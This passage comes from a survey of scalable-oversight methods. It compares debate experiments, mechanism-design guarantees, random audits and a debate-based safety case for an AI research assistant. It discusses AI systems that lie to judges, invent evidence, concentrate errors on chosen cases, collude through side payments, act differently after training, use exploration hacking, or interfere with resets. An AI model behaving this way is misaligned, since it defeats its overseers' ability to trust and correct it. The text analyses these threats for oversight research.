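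### Does debate reward the truth?

In 2024, groups led by Akbir Khan, Zachary Kenton and Samuel Arnesen ran experiments on debates between language models. Khan's group gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton's group used stronger models as debaters than as judges, and Arnesen's group trained models to win debates by playing against themselves. Their usual baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser that argues for the right or the wrong answer at random. Kenton's group pointed out that this baseline is easy to beat, because half of the time the judge hears only the wrong side.

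A judge's accuracy can also be misleading. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge that believes everything it is told. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to a school mathematics problem to defend, it chose the right one more than 90 percent of the time. The credulous judge would therefore be right just as often, but it would reward a lie as much as the truth.

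They propose to measure the *agent score difference* instead. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for a false one, and compares how strongly the judge believes each answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing it defended, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing that defended, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The difference is zero for the credulous judge, who believes both agents equally.

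In Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, the judge was GPT-4o-mini and the questions were 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that another model had written. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. For the results, they replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score. Under their formula, the difference is twice the gap between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

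| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the judge's two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone, hears no arguments | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate did much better than consultancy but only a little better than giving the judge no arguments at all. On average, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 81 percent on its own and about 85 percent in the simultaneous debates. Strikingly, a judge that could question its adviser, as in consultancy, was much easier to mislead than one that only read a single argument. Longer debates made no clear difference, perhaps because school mathematics doesn't give debaters much to say in later rounds.

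Agents that were more persuasive overall also had a larger advantage when they told the truth in a debate. Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may keep working as models improve. But the trend is based on five agents. It was also steeper when the judge read a single unopposed argument, so opposition between debaters can't fully explain it.

The agent score difference is closer to what the theory describes than accuracy is, because it measures how much an agent's score falls when it lies. It is still not a measure of incentive slack, which depends on the best lie available. The experiment tested one lie per question, told by a model instructed to argue for it, and a system in training could look for a lie that works better. The figures are also averages, so lying may have scored higher than telling the truth on some questions, even though the truth scored higher overall.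 Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst questions in future work, because a system that can do serious damage may need to succeed only once.

### When debaters mislead the judge

Competition between debaters was clearly harmful on a different task. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to find errors in answers that GPT-4 had written. In competitive debates, the models took opposite sides and tried to convince a judge, while in consensus debates they tried to agree. In the paper's proposed collaborative debates, the models quote evidence, admit weaknesses in their own arguments and add what the other missed.

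They score each method by its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are right, and its *recall*, the share of errors that it finds. F1 combines the two with equal weight, while F2 gives more weight to recall. These are the averages over three tasks for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with one of the debaters' models also acting as the judge:

| Method | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 74.9 | 82.2 |
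| Llama 3.1 alone | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| Competitive debate, GPT-4o-mini judges | 60.1 | 56.4 |
| Competitive debate, Llama 3.1 judges | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Consensus debate, GPT-4o-mini first | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Collaborative debate, GPT-4o-mini judges | 76.3 | 86.3 |

When GPT-4o-mini debated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the F2 score of competitive debate fell to 24.9. In the transcripts, competitive debaters invented evidence, misread the task requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus debaters instead repeated each other's points, and a stronger model often gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

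The collaborative version had the best F2 score for all six pairs of models in the main comparison, but its advantage over a single model was small. In a repetition with ten random seeds, it beat the better of the two models by 2.6 points when GPT-4o-mini was paired with Llama 3.1 and acted as the judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4 when paired with the weaker Mistral Small, compared with 81.0 alone. There is room for improvement, since a judge that always picked whichever model was right would make 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model.

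F2 also rewards flagging every answer as wrong. If 60 percent of the answers contain an error, a rule that does this scores 88. We can work out precision and recall from the published F1 and F2 scores for the task of writing mathematics problems. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, collaborative debate with Llama 3.1 caught practically every error, but only 64 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. Competitive debate caught 64 percent of the errors, and 67 percent of the answers it flagged contained one. So competitive debate mainly made the judge flag fewer answers. Missing errors is the more dangerous mistake for an evaluator meant to keep flawed patches out, but the judge was hardly better at telling good answers from bad ones in the collaborative debate.

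Chen and colleagues explain the failure of competitive debate with a theorem. In their model, the debaters' rewards depend only on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the judge already knows and what the debaters say. Such a debate always has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information about the truth, so competition alone doesn't guarantee a verdict better than the judge's own opinion.

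This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that a zero-sum debate has no bad equilibrium. That argument requires a truthful debater to have a winning strategy, which it has in the theory of debate because the judge checks a step at the end, and the result depends on the truth. In the model of Chen and colleagues the judge checks nothing, so the debaters, like reviewers rewarded only for approval, play the same game whether GPT-4's answer is right or wrong.

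The paper also ranks collaborative debate above the other two in theory, but it gets this result by giving the collaborative debaters a different goal, which is to tell the judge as much as possible about the right answer. An evaluator that could give AI systems that goal would hardly need a mechanism. The cooperating debaters of Lechner and colleagues also start with the shared goal of avoiding mistakes. Both results may help with systems that have good goals and different information, but they don't help with two systems that both aim to get a flawed patch accepted.

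The experiment also did not test how models respond to rewards. The competitive and collaborative debaters were given different instructions, and neither group was trained on the verdicts. A model told to win by any means may lie even when lying loses the debate, because it is following instructions. Debaters trained on the verdicts might learn that a particular judge punishes invented evidence, or they might learn to invent it more convincingly.

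### A proven error rate that nobody has measured

The rewinding protocol is the only case here where researchers both ran a system and stated a proven limit on the error for each question. But in Guan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, every run used a system that followed the protocol honestly, and the judge accepted every time. The experiment therefore measured the protocol's overhead and did not test the error rate of one in a trillion, which comes entirely from the proof.

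The test cases were also favourable. The image classifier identified only 59.4 percent of digits correctly, but each computation took a majority vote over many of its guesses. Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images for which a vote over 256 guesses accepted the right digit by a comfortable margin. Typically, about 30 percent of the guesses would have had to change to reverse the result, so about 76 checks were enough. If changing 5 percent could have reversed it, the judge would have needed about 555 checks.

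The judge saved time only on large computations. With 256 guesses, it took nearly 7,000 times as long as counting the votes directly. It broke even at about seven million guesses, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. This comparison understates the benefit, because the classifier's guesses were already stored in a table. If each guess required asking a person, the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time.

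An error rate of one in a trillion is too low to measure directly, but researchers could weaken the protocol until errors were common enough to observe. If 31 percent of the guesses must be false to support a false result, a lying system escapes five random checks about 16 percent of the time. Researchers could test that figure with a few hundred runs of a system that lies as effectively as it can. A close match would give more reason to trust the same calculation for 76 checks. The test would also reveal practical faults that the proof rules out by assumption, such as a system that keeps notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind.

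### What a test of the other bounds would take

An experimenter testing debates would have to measure the error on each question separately, by repeating the debate on that question. If 299 independent debates all end in the right verdict, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a wrong one is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 debates without an error. One debate on each of 100 different questions is a much weaker test. If all the verdicts were right, it would show only that the average error on questions of that kind is probably below 3 percent.

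The dishonest debater would also have to be good at lying. An experimenter can train it against a fixed opponent until it stops improving, but this shows only that this kind of training found no better lie. The debater's improvement is a lower bound on the incentive slack of its starting strategy.

Measuring the slack itself is harder still when the theory requires it to be very small. In the three-level example of prover-estimator debate, the slack had to stay below 0.00004. If the rewards vary as much as a coin flip between 0 and 1, an experimenter would need about 150 million debates just to reduce the standard error to that size. A protocol whose guarantee depends on one fixed truthful strategy is easier to test, because the experimenter can play that strategy and train only the opponent.

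Experimenters need to take as much care with the judge as with the debaters. If debate does better than a single adviser with a judge that has never seen either, the opponent may simply be keeping the first debater away from arguments that happen to fool this judge. To find out whether debate lets a judge settle harder questions, as the theory predicts, an experimenter could train one judge on debates and another on the arguments of single advisers, then compare them.

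All of this requires questions with known answers, and the questions that matter most to an evaluator don't have them. Researchers could instead generate artificial networks of claims, fix in advance which are true, and train small models to debate them. They could then test whether the error grows with the size of the network, including networks too large for a person to check. The results would apply to real debates only if the claims in real arguments are connected in a similar way. In particular, the networks would have to contain obfuscated arguments about as often as a capable system would produce them, and nobody knows how often that is.

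## When is an approximate guarantee worth having?

Suppose experiments confirm that each of a protocol's verdicts has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts and who gains when one is wrong.

### When errors add up

An AI system's report on a large piece of software may contain 200 claims. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all 200 will be right only about 13 percent of the time. An evaluator whose decision depends on every claim would usually be relying on at least one that is false.

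The chance that every claim in a report is true depends heavily on how the errors are related. If the claims are always right or wrong together, they are all right 99 percent of the time. But if a system put exactly two false claims, chosen at random, in every report, each claim would still be wrong only 1 percent of the time, yet no report would be completely true. Obfuscated arguments rely on this same pattern.

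To keep the chance of any false claim below 5 percent, however the errors are related, the evaluator needs the chance of error on each claim to be at most 0.025 percent. Some protocols can achieve this easily. If each debate is right two thirds of the time, the evaluator needs 150 debates per claim instead of 83. But in the patch mechanism with small fines, the minimum number of steps rises from about 600 to 24,000.

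A decision may be easier to make if it doesn't depend on every claim. If a conclusion needs only 190 of the 200 claims to be true and the errors are independent, the chance that too many are false is below one in 100,000. Some conclusions can't be relaxed this way. For example, a program with one back door is unsafe even if its other 199 components are safe.

### Who chooses where the errors fall

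Suppose 100 of every 10,000 patches change the code that checks passwords. A protocol with an average error of 1 percent gets 100 of the 10,000 verdicts wrong, and all of them could be on those patches. More generally, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/s on a group that makes up a share s of the questions. To be sure of an error below 1 percent on the password patches, the evaluator would need an average error below 0.01 percent.

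The evaluator could instead establish a separate error bound for password patches, but this works only for groups of patches it can identify in advance. A model may deliberately concentrate its errors on patches that affect a weakness the evaluator has never considered. A bound on the error on each question prevents this.

Even then, the direction of the error matters. Pei and Strulovici define virtual implementation using total variation distance, the largest difference between the actual and desired probability of any set of outcomes. A distance of 1 percent would allow the worst possible outcome to occur 1 percent of the time. But in virtual implementation the evaluator designs the lottery, so it can usually choose errors that do little harm. The 400-step patch mechanism, for example, never accepts a flawed patch. By contrast, the rewinding protocol and the debate with a random critic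 always pass a truthful system, so their only errors are false claims that the evaluator accepts.

### One decision or ten thousand

If a wrong verdict costs $1,000 to correct, an evaluator that makes 10,000 decisions with a 1 percent error rate should expect to lose about $100,000. If the errors are independent, there will nearly always be between 80 and 120 of them, so the loss is fairly predictable. If the evaluator instead makes one irreversible decision with the same error rate, and an error would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, but the actual loss will be either nothing or $10 billion.

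Write L for the loss from an error and B for the benefit of relying on the protocol instead of waiting for a slower check. On average, relying on it pays if

εL < B.

With a benefit of $50 per decision, the evaluator in the first case can tolerate an error of up to 5 percent. In the second case, even a benefit of $1 million would justify an error of at most one in 10,000. The formula treats a small chance of disaster as equal to its average cost, so an evaluator that couldn't survive a $10 billion loss should require an even smaller error.

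Reversible decisions also give the evaluator time to learn. If it notices that accepted patches keep causing crashes, it can change the protocol before many more decisions go wrong. With a single irreversible decision, the evaluator may not discover a problem until it has caused a disaster.

### Carrying out the unwanted outcome

Virtual implementation works only if the evaluator carries out the outcomes it would rather avoid. Sen and Abreu's approach, for instance, may require it to reject 1 percent of the patches that all the reviewers have called sound, chosen at random. By the time the evaluator makes that random choice, the reviewers have already told it the truth, so it would do better to quietly accept the patch. If the reviewers expect this, they lose their reason to tell the truth.

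In the 400-step mechanism, a false first report costs a reviewer about 0.0033 on average, while the fines it might avoid come to as much as 0.0032. So if the reviewers think there is more than a 4 percent chance that the evaluator will ignore the lottery when it comes up, the proof fails at its first step. The two-round version tolerates more doubt about the evaluator, because the first report doesn't affect the reviewer's own fine. Any chance that the evaluator will keep its word gives reviewers some incentive to report truthfully, although the incentive weakens as that chance falls.

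Some guarantees need less firm commitment. Iakovlev's evaluator does better by keeping a little discretion. Iakovlev counts a payoff as achievable if evaluators can get arbitrarily close to it as their commitment approaches certainty, and he compares this to virtual implementation.

An evaluator's commitment is most credible when it makes many similar decisions and others can see the results. For example, if an evaluator follows a rule to revise 2 percent of sound patches, there is less than a 5 percent chance that it will revise none out of 150, so such a record would suggest that it isn't following the rule. A program that makes the draw and carries out the result automatically would also help. For a single, important decision, there is no record to inspect, and the evaluator is most tempted to override the program.

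The evaluator may also find some outcomes easier to commit to than others. *Safe Implementation* (2023) points out that standard theory lets the designer use any punishment, but in practice some are unacceptable, perhaps only in certain states. An evaluator would probably be willing to send an urgent security fix back for revision, but not to reject it. The 400-step mechanism is easier to commit to because it never rejects a sound patch.

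The outcome of the draw also has to be final. If the developers can resubmit a rejected patch and the evaluator accepts it a week later, rejection matters little to the reviewers and their incentives shrink. Banerjee and colleagues study agents who can renegotiate the outcome after the mechanism has chosen it. They find that implementation becomes much more difficult, even with hard evidence, and in one of their examples the buyer must be able to prove much more. Evaluators can also change the rules for the next round, and a reviewer that expects stricter rules after revealing its bias has a reason to hide it. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to its mechanism, and leave open what happens if it redesigns the mechanism after seeing how the agents behave.

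An exact mechanism would avoid the unwanted outcomes, because its lotteries run only if an agent departs from equilibrium. But exact mechanisms are harder to find when each agent has private information. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists implementation by finite mechanisms in which agents just report their information as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

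Random audits can replace the lottery if the evaluator can find the truth by checking. In the earlier spot-check example, the evaluator has to audit slightly more than 50 of every 1,000 patches, while the 400-step mechanism gives the undesired outcome for about 20. At these settings, audits are better if each one costs less than about 40 percent as much as an undesired outcome. Audits also work with a single reviewer that cares only about approval, where virtual implementation is impossible.

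Audits also require some commitment from the evaluator, who will find nothing in them if every reviewer is truthful and may be tempted to stop. But continuing unnecessary audits is easier than rejecting a patch you know is good. The lottery remains useful where no examination could settle the question and the reviewers' preferences are the evaluator's only source of information.

### Outside motives

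A small incentive to tell the truth protects the evaluator only if the system has no larger reason to lie. In the debate with a random critic, the defender of a false claim may win 63 times in 64, while a truthful defender always wins. Suppose the defender also values the acceptance of a flawed patch at w, measured in wins. Lying then pays if

(63/64)(1 + w) > 1,

so an outside motive worth only 1.6 percent of a win is enough. If the defender must instead win all 293 debates in a series to earn one reward, a lie succeeds about 1 percent of the time. The outside motive would then have to be worth about 100 times the reward.

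An evaluator usually can't measure w, so a wide margin is more useful than a precise proof that truth is slightly better. Holland and colleagues make the related point that gains from a hidden objective may cancel or exceed the rewards added for accurate reports.

Agents can also give one another motives to lie. In the two-round patch mechanism, a false later report brings a fine of 1, but a false first report reduces a reviewer's payoff by only 0.0033. Suppose the patch is flawed and the three reviewers sit in a circle, each promising to pay the next one 0.01 for calling the patch sound in its first report. Each reviewer now does better by lying in that report. Because later reports are judged against the first ones, the fines then punish anyone who tells the truth later. The promised payments cancel out, and each reviewer gets 0.98 instead of 0.01.

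The proof assumes that only the evaluator can set payments, so it doesn't cover agents who pay each other. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a general result by Jackson and Wilkie that even a game with a Pareto-efficient equilibrium may end in inefficient equilibria once players can commit to unlimited payments to each other. The protocol's good incentives are therefore of limited use if the evaluator doesn't control what the agents can promise one another outside it.

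A system with no preference between outcomes causes a different problem, because any outside motive, however small, can decide what it does. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) considers two agents who may be indifferent between outcomes, a case that Sen and Abreu's result for two agents excludes. Suppose agent 1 prefers B to A and agent 2 doesn't care, so B is the efficient choice. Agent 2 loses nothing by acting as if it preferred either one, and this can lead to two equilibria with different outcomes. The paper proves that no rule that always picks a single efficient outcome is virtually implementable in this setting, even with only two alternatives.

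Holland and colleagues argue that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the transcript may also convey things to the judge that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Their sketch is the most detailed account so far of how a developer could use an approximate guarantee from debate.

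In the sketch, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have trained the system by debate, with prover-estimator debate in mind, and have to defend four claims:

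1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on continued training. Debates evaluate every answer and action while the system is in use, and the developers retrain it at regular intervals. Otherwise the system might behave well in training and differently afterwards, because its tasks have changed or because it was only pretending.

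Retraining can't remove the error that debate itself allows. Write ρ for the most that a single decision can cost, k for the delay before retraining and T for the number of decisions. Up to constant factors, Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit on the total loss of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is the loss from reacting late, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second is the loss from the remaining errors, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If k is 100 decisions and ε′ is 1 percent, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. After that, most of the possible loss comes from errors that more training of the same kind won't correct.

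The argument needs tolerance for error in its fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as the system can make it. They then argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the system can't take that many before the reset. A separate check of the finished paper makes sabotage harder, because the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate in a series.

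The numbers here depend on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1 percent, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in five million contains that many. But a system that can choose when to fail could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. It would still average 1 percent, and it could sabotage a third of the runs unless the retraining or the final check stopped it. A developer would therefore need a limit on the errors in each run as well as on the average.

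The runs must also be isolated from one another, or errors could accumulate across them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset or coordinate with other copies of itself without communicating.

#### Where the evidence is missing

The biggest gap is in the first claim. A developer can see that further training no longer improves performance, but exploration hacking could be the reason. Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards in this way, and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust ones. One proposal is to train one debater further while holding the other fixed and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. Buhl and colleagues also assume that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but they describe this as mostly a hunch.

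The second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument to its end and consults a judge about each one. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The theorem for prover-estimator debate, published after the sketch, proves part of the first point, but only on average and at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence for stability, which matters more for the protocol's usefulness than its safety.

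The sketch describes good human judgment as likely to be one of the hardest things to ensure. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but systematic ones won't. A false argument might also use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims. Each sub-claim may look correct to a judge who sees only one at a time, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against the inconsistency. The sketch also uses a model to imitate the human judges during training, so the developer must show that this model doesn't misrepresent them.

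In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail. Retraining comes too late if the first error causes the disaster, and showing that a disaster takes some minimum number of bad actions doesn't help if that number is one. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. UK AISI mentions averaging over many outputs so that nothing depends on a single response. Both ideas would help against scattered errors, but less against a system that makes the same error in every candidate or output.

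Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They still see a use for it, because a system in a carefully limited setting could do safety research that developers need before they build more dangerous systems.

### From a theorem to a particular model

UK AISI defends asymptotic guarantees partly as a way to reason about systems that don't exist yet. Tests on questions people can check may overstate how well an oversight method works, because oversight is easiest on those questions. A theorem can explain why a method should keep working on harder questions, and researchers can then test the theorem's assumptions without superhuman tasks. Buhl and colleagues add that the approach replaces the vague question of whether a system is scheming with the more definite question of whether it is passing up reward.

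They also expect developers to combine the guarantee with other arguments for safety. If a developer has two independent arguments and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are. Independence is hard to achieve here too, because a test of the model's behaviour and a debate theorem might both rely on the same mistaken human judgments.

The opposing view is that such a theorem gives very little information about the model a developer has trained. It may not specify how much training, data and network capacity is enough, or establish whether this model had it. The impossibility result for latent knowledge strengthens this objection, because an honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's mistakes can earn the same reward in training. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems it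 raised were worth solving for other approaches.

The arithmetic favours the sceptics when a developer is deciding whether to use a particular system. Suppose a theorem limits the error to 1 percent at equilibrium, and the developer is 90 percent confident that training reached one. If training didn't, the model might be wrong every time, so the overall chance of a wrong answer could reach 10.9 percent. Proving a limit of 0.1 percent would reduce this only to 10.1 percent, while keeping the 1 percent limit and raising confidence in training to 99 percent would reduce it to about 2 percent.

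The theorem is more useful earlier, when the developer is choosing what to train. If lying is the winning strategy at a protocol's equilibrium, better training makes the problem worse, and the developer can learn this without training anything. Once the model exists, evidence about that model matters more than a slightly tighter bound.

### Comparing the protocols

The uses in the last column assume that the evaluator has dealt with outside motives and that the listed assumptions hold at least approximately.

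| Protocol | Kind of approximation | Main assumptions | Tolerable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact finite mechanism with payments | None in equilibrium | Agents know the state, their preferences change with it in a suitable way, and the evaluator can fine each separately | Repeated decisions with agents whose preferences the evaluator understands well |
| Virtual mechanisms, following Sen and Abreu | Per-question error of at most ε | Three or more agents know the state and rank lotteries differently in different states; the evaluator carries out unwanted outcomes | Many reversible decisions with a public record |
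| Pei and Strulovici's mechanisms for costly information | Small per-question error, but only in one equilibrium | Unexpected preferences are rare and rewards cover the cost of investigating | Reversible decisions where the evaluator can see that agents investigate |
| Banerjee and colleagues' evidence mechanism | None in equilibrium | At least two agents know the state; evidence differs between states and nobody can forge it | Important decisions where any serious flaw would leave evidence |
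| Random audits | No gain from lying, but honest mistakes remain | Audits usually reveal the truth and the system cares about the fine | Many decisions with limited damage from each error |
| Proper scoring rules | Report error | A later result depends on the truth, and outside interests are small beside the reward | Estimates that aren't close to a decision threshold |
| Peer scoring, as in Bergemann and colleagues | Honest reports in one equilibrium | Agents with different information have different beliefs about one another, rewards can be very large, and agents don't collude | Rankings and training signals, with another check before anyone acts |
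| Doubly-efficient debate | Per-question error of up to 40 percent, less with repetition | Debaters predict human judgments accurately, and no single judgment matters much | Questions people would usually get right if they could follow every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Average error | Training comes close to equilibrium, arguments are stable, and the debaters have similar knowledge | Many low-stakes decisions with continued training |
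| Debate with a random critic | Per-question error | Conclusions survive some false claims, and judges are consistent | Single decisions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence |
| Rewinding one system | Per-question error | The evaluator can restore the system's whole state, and the result survives some wrong human answers | Large computations built from human judgments, with a clear result |
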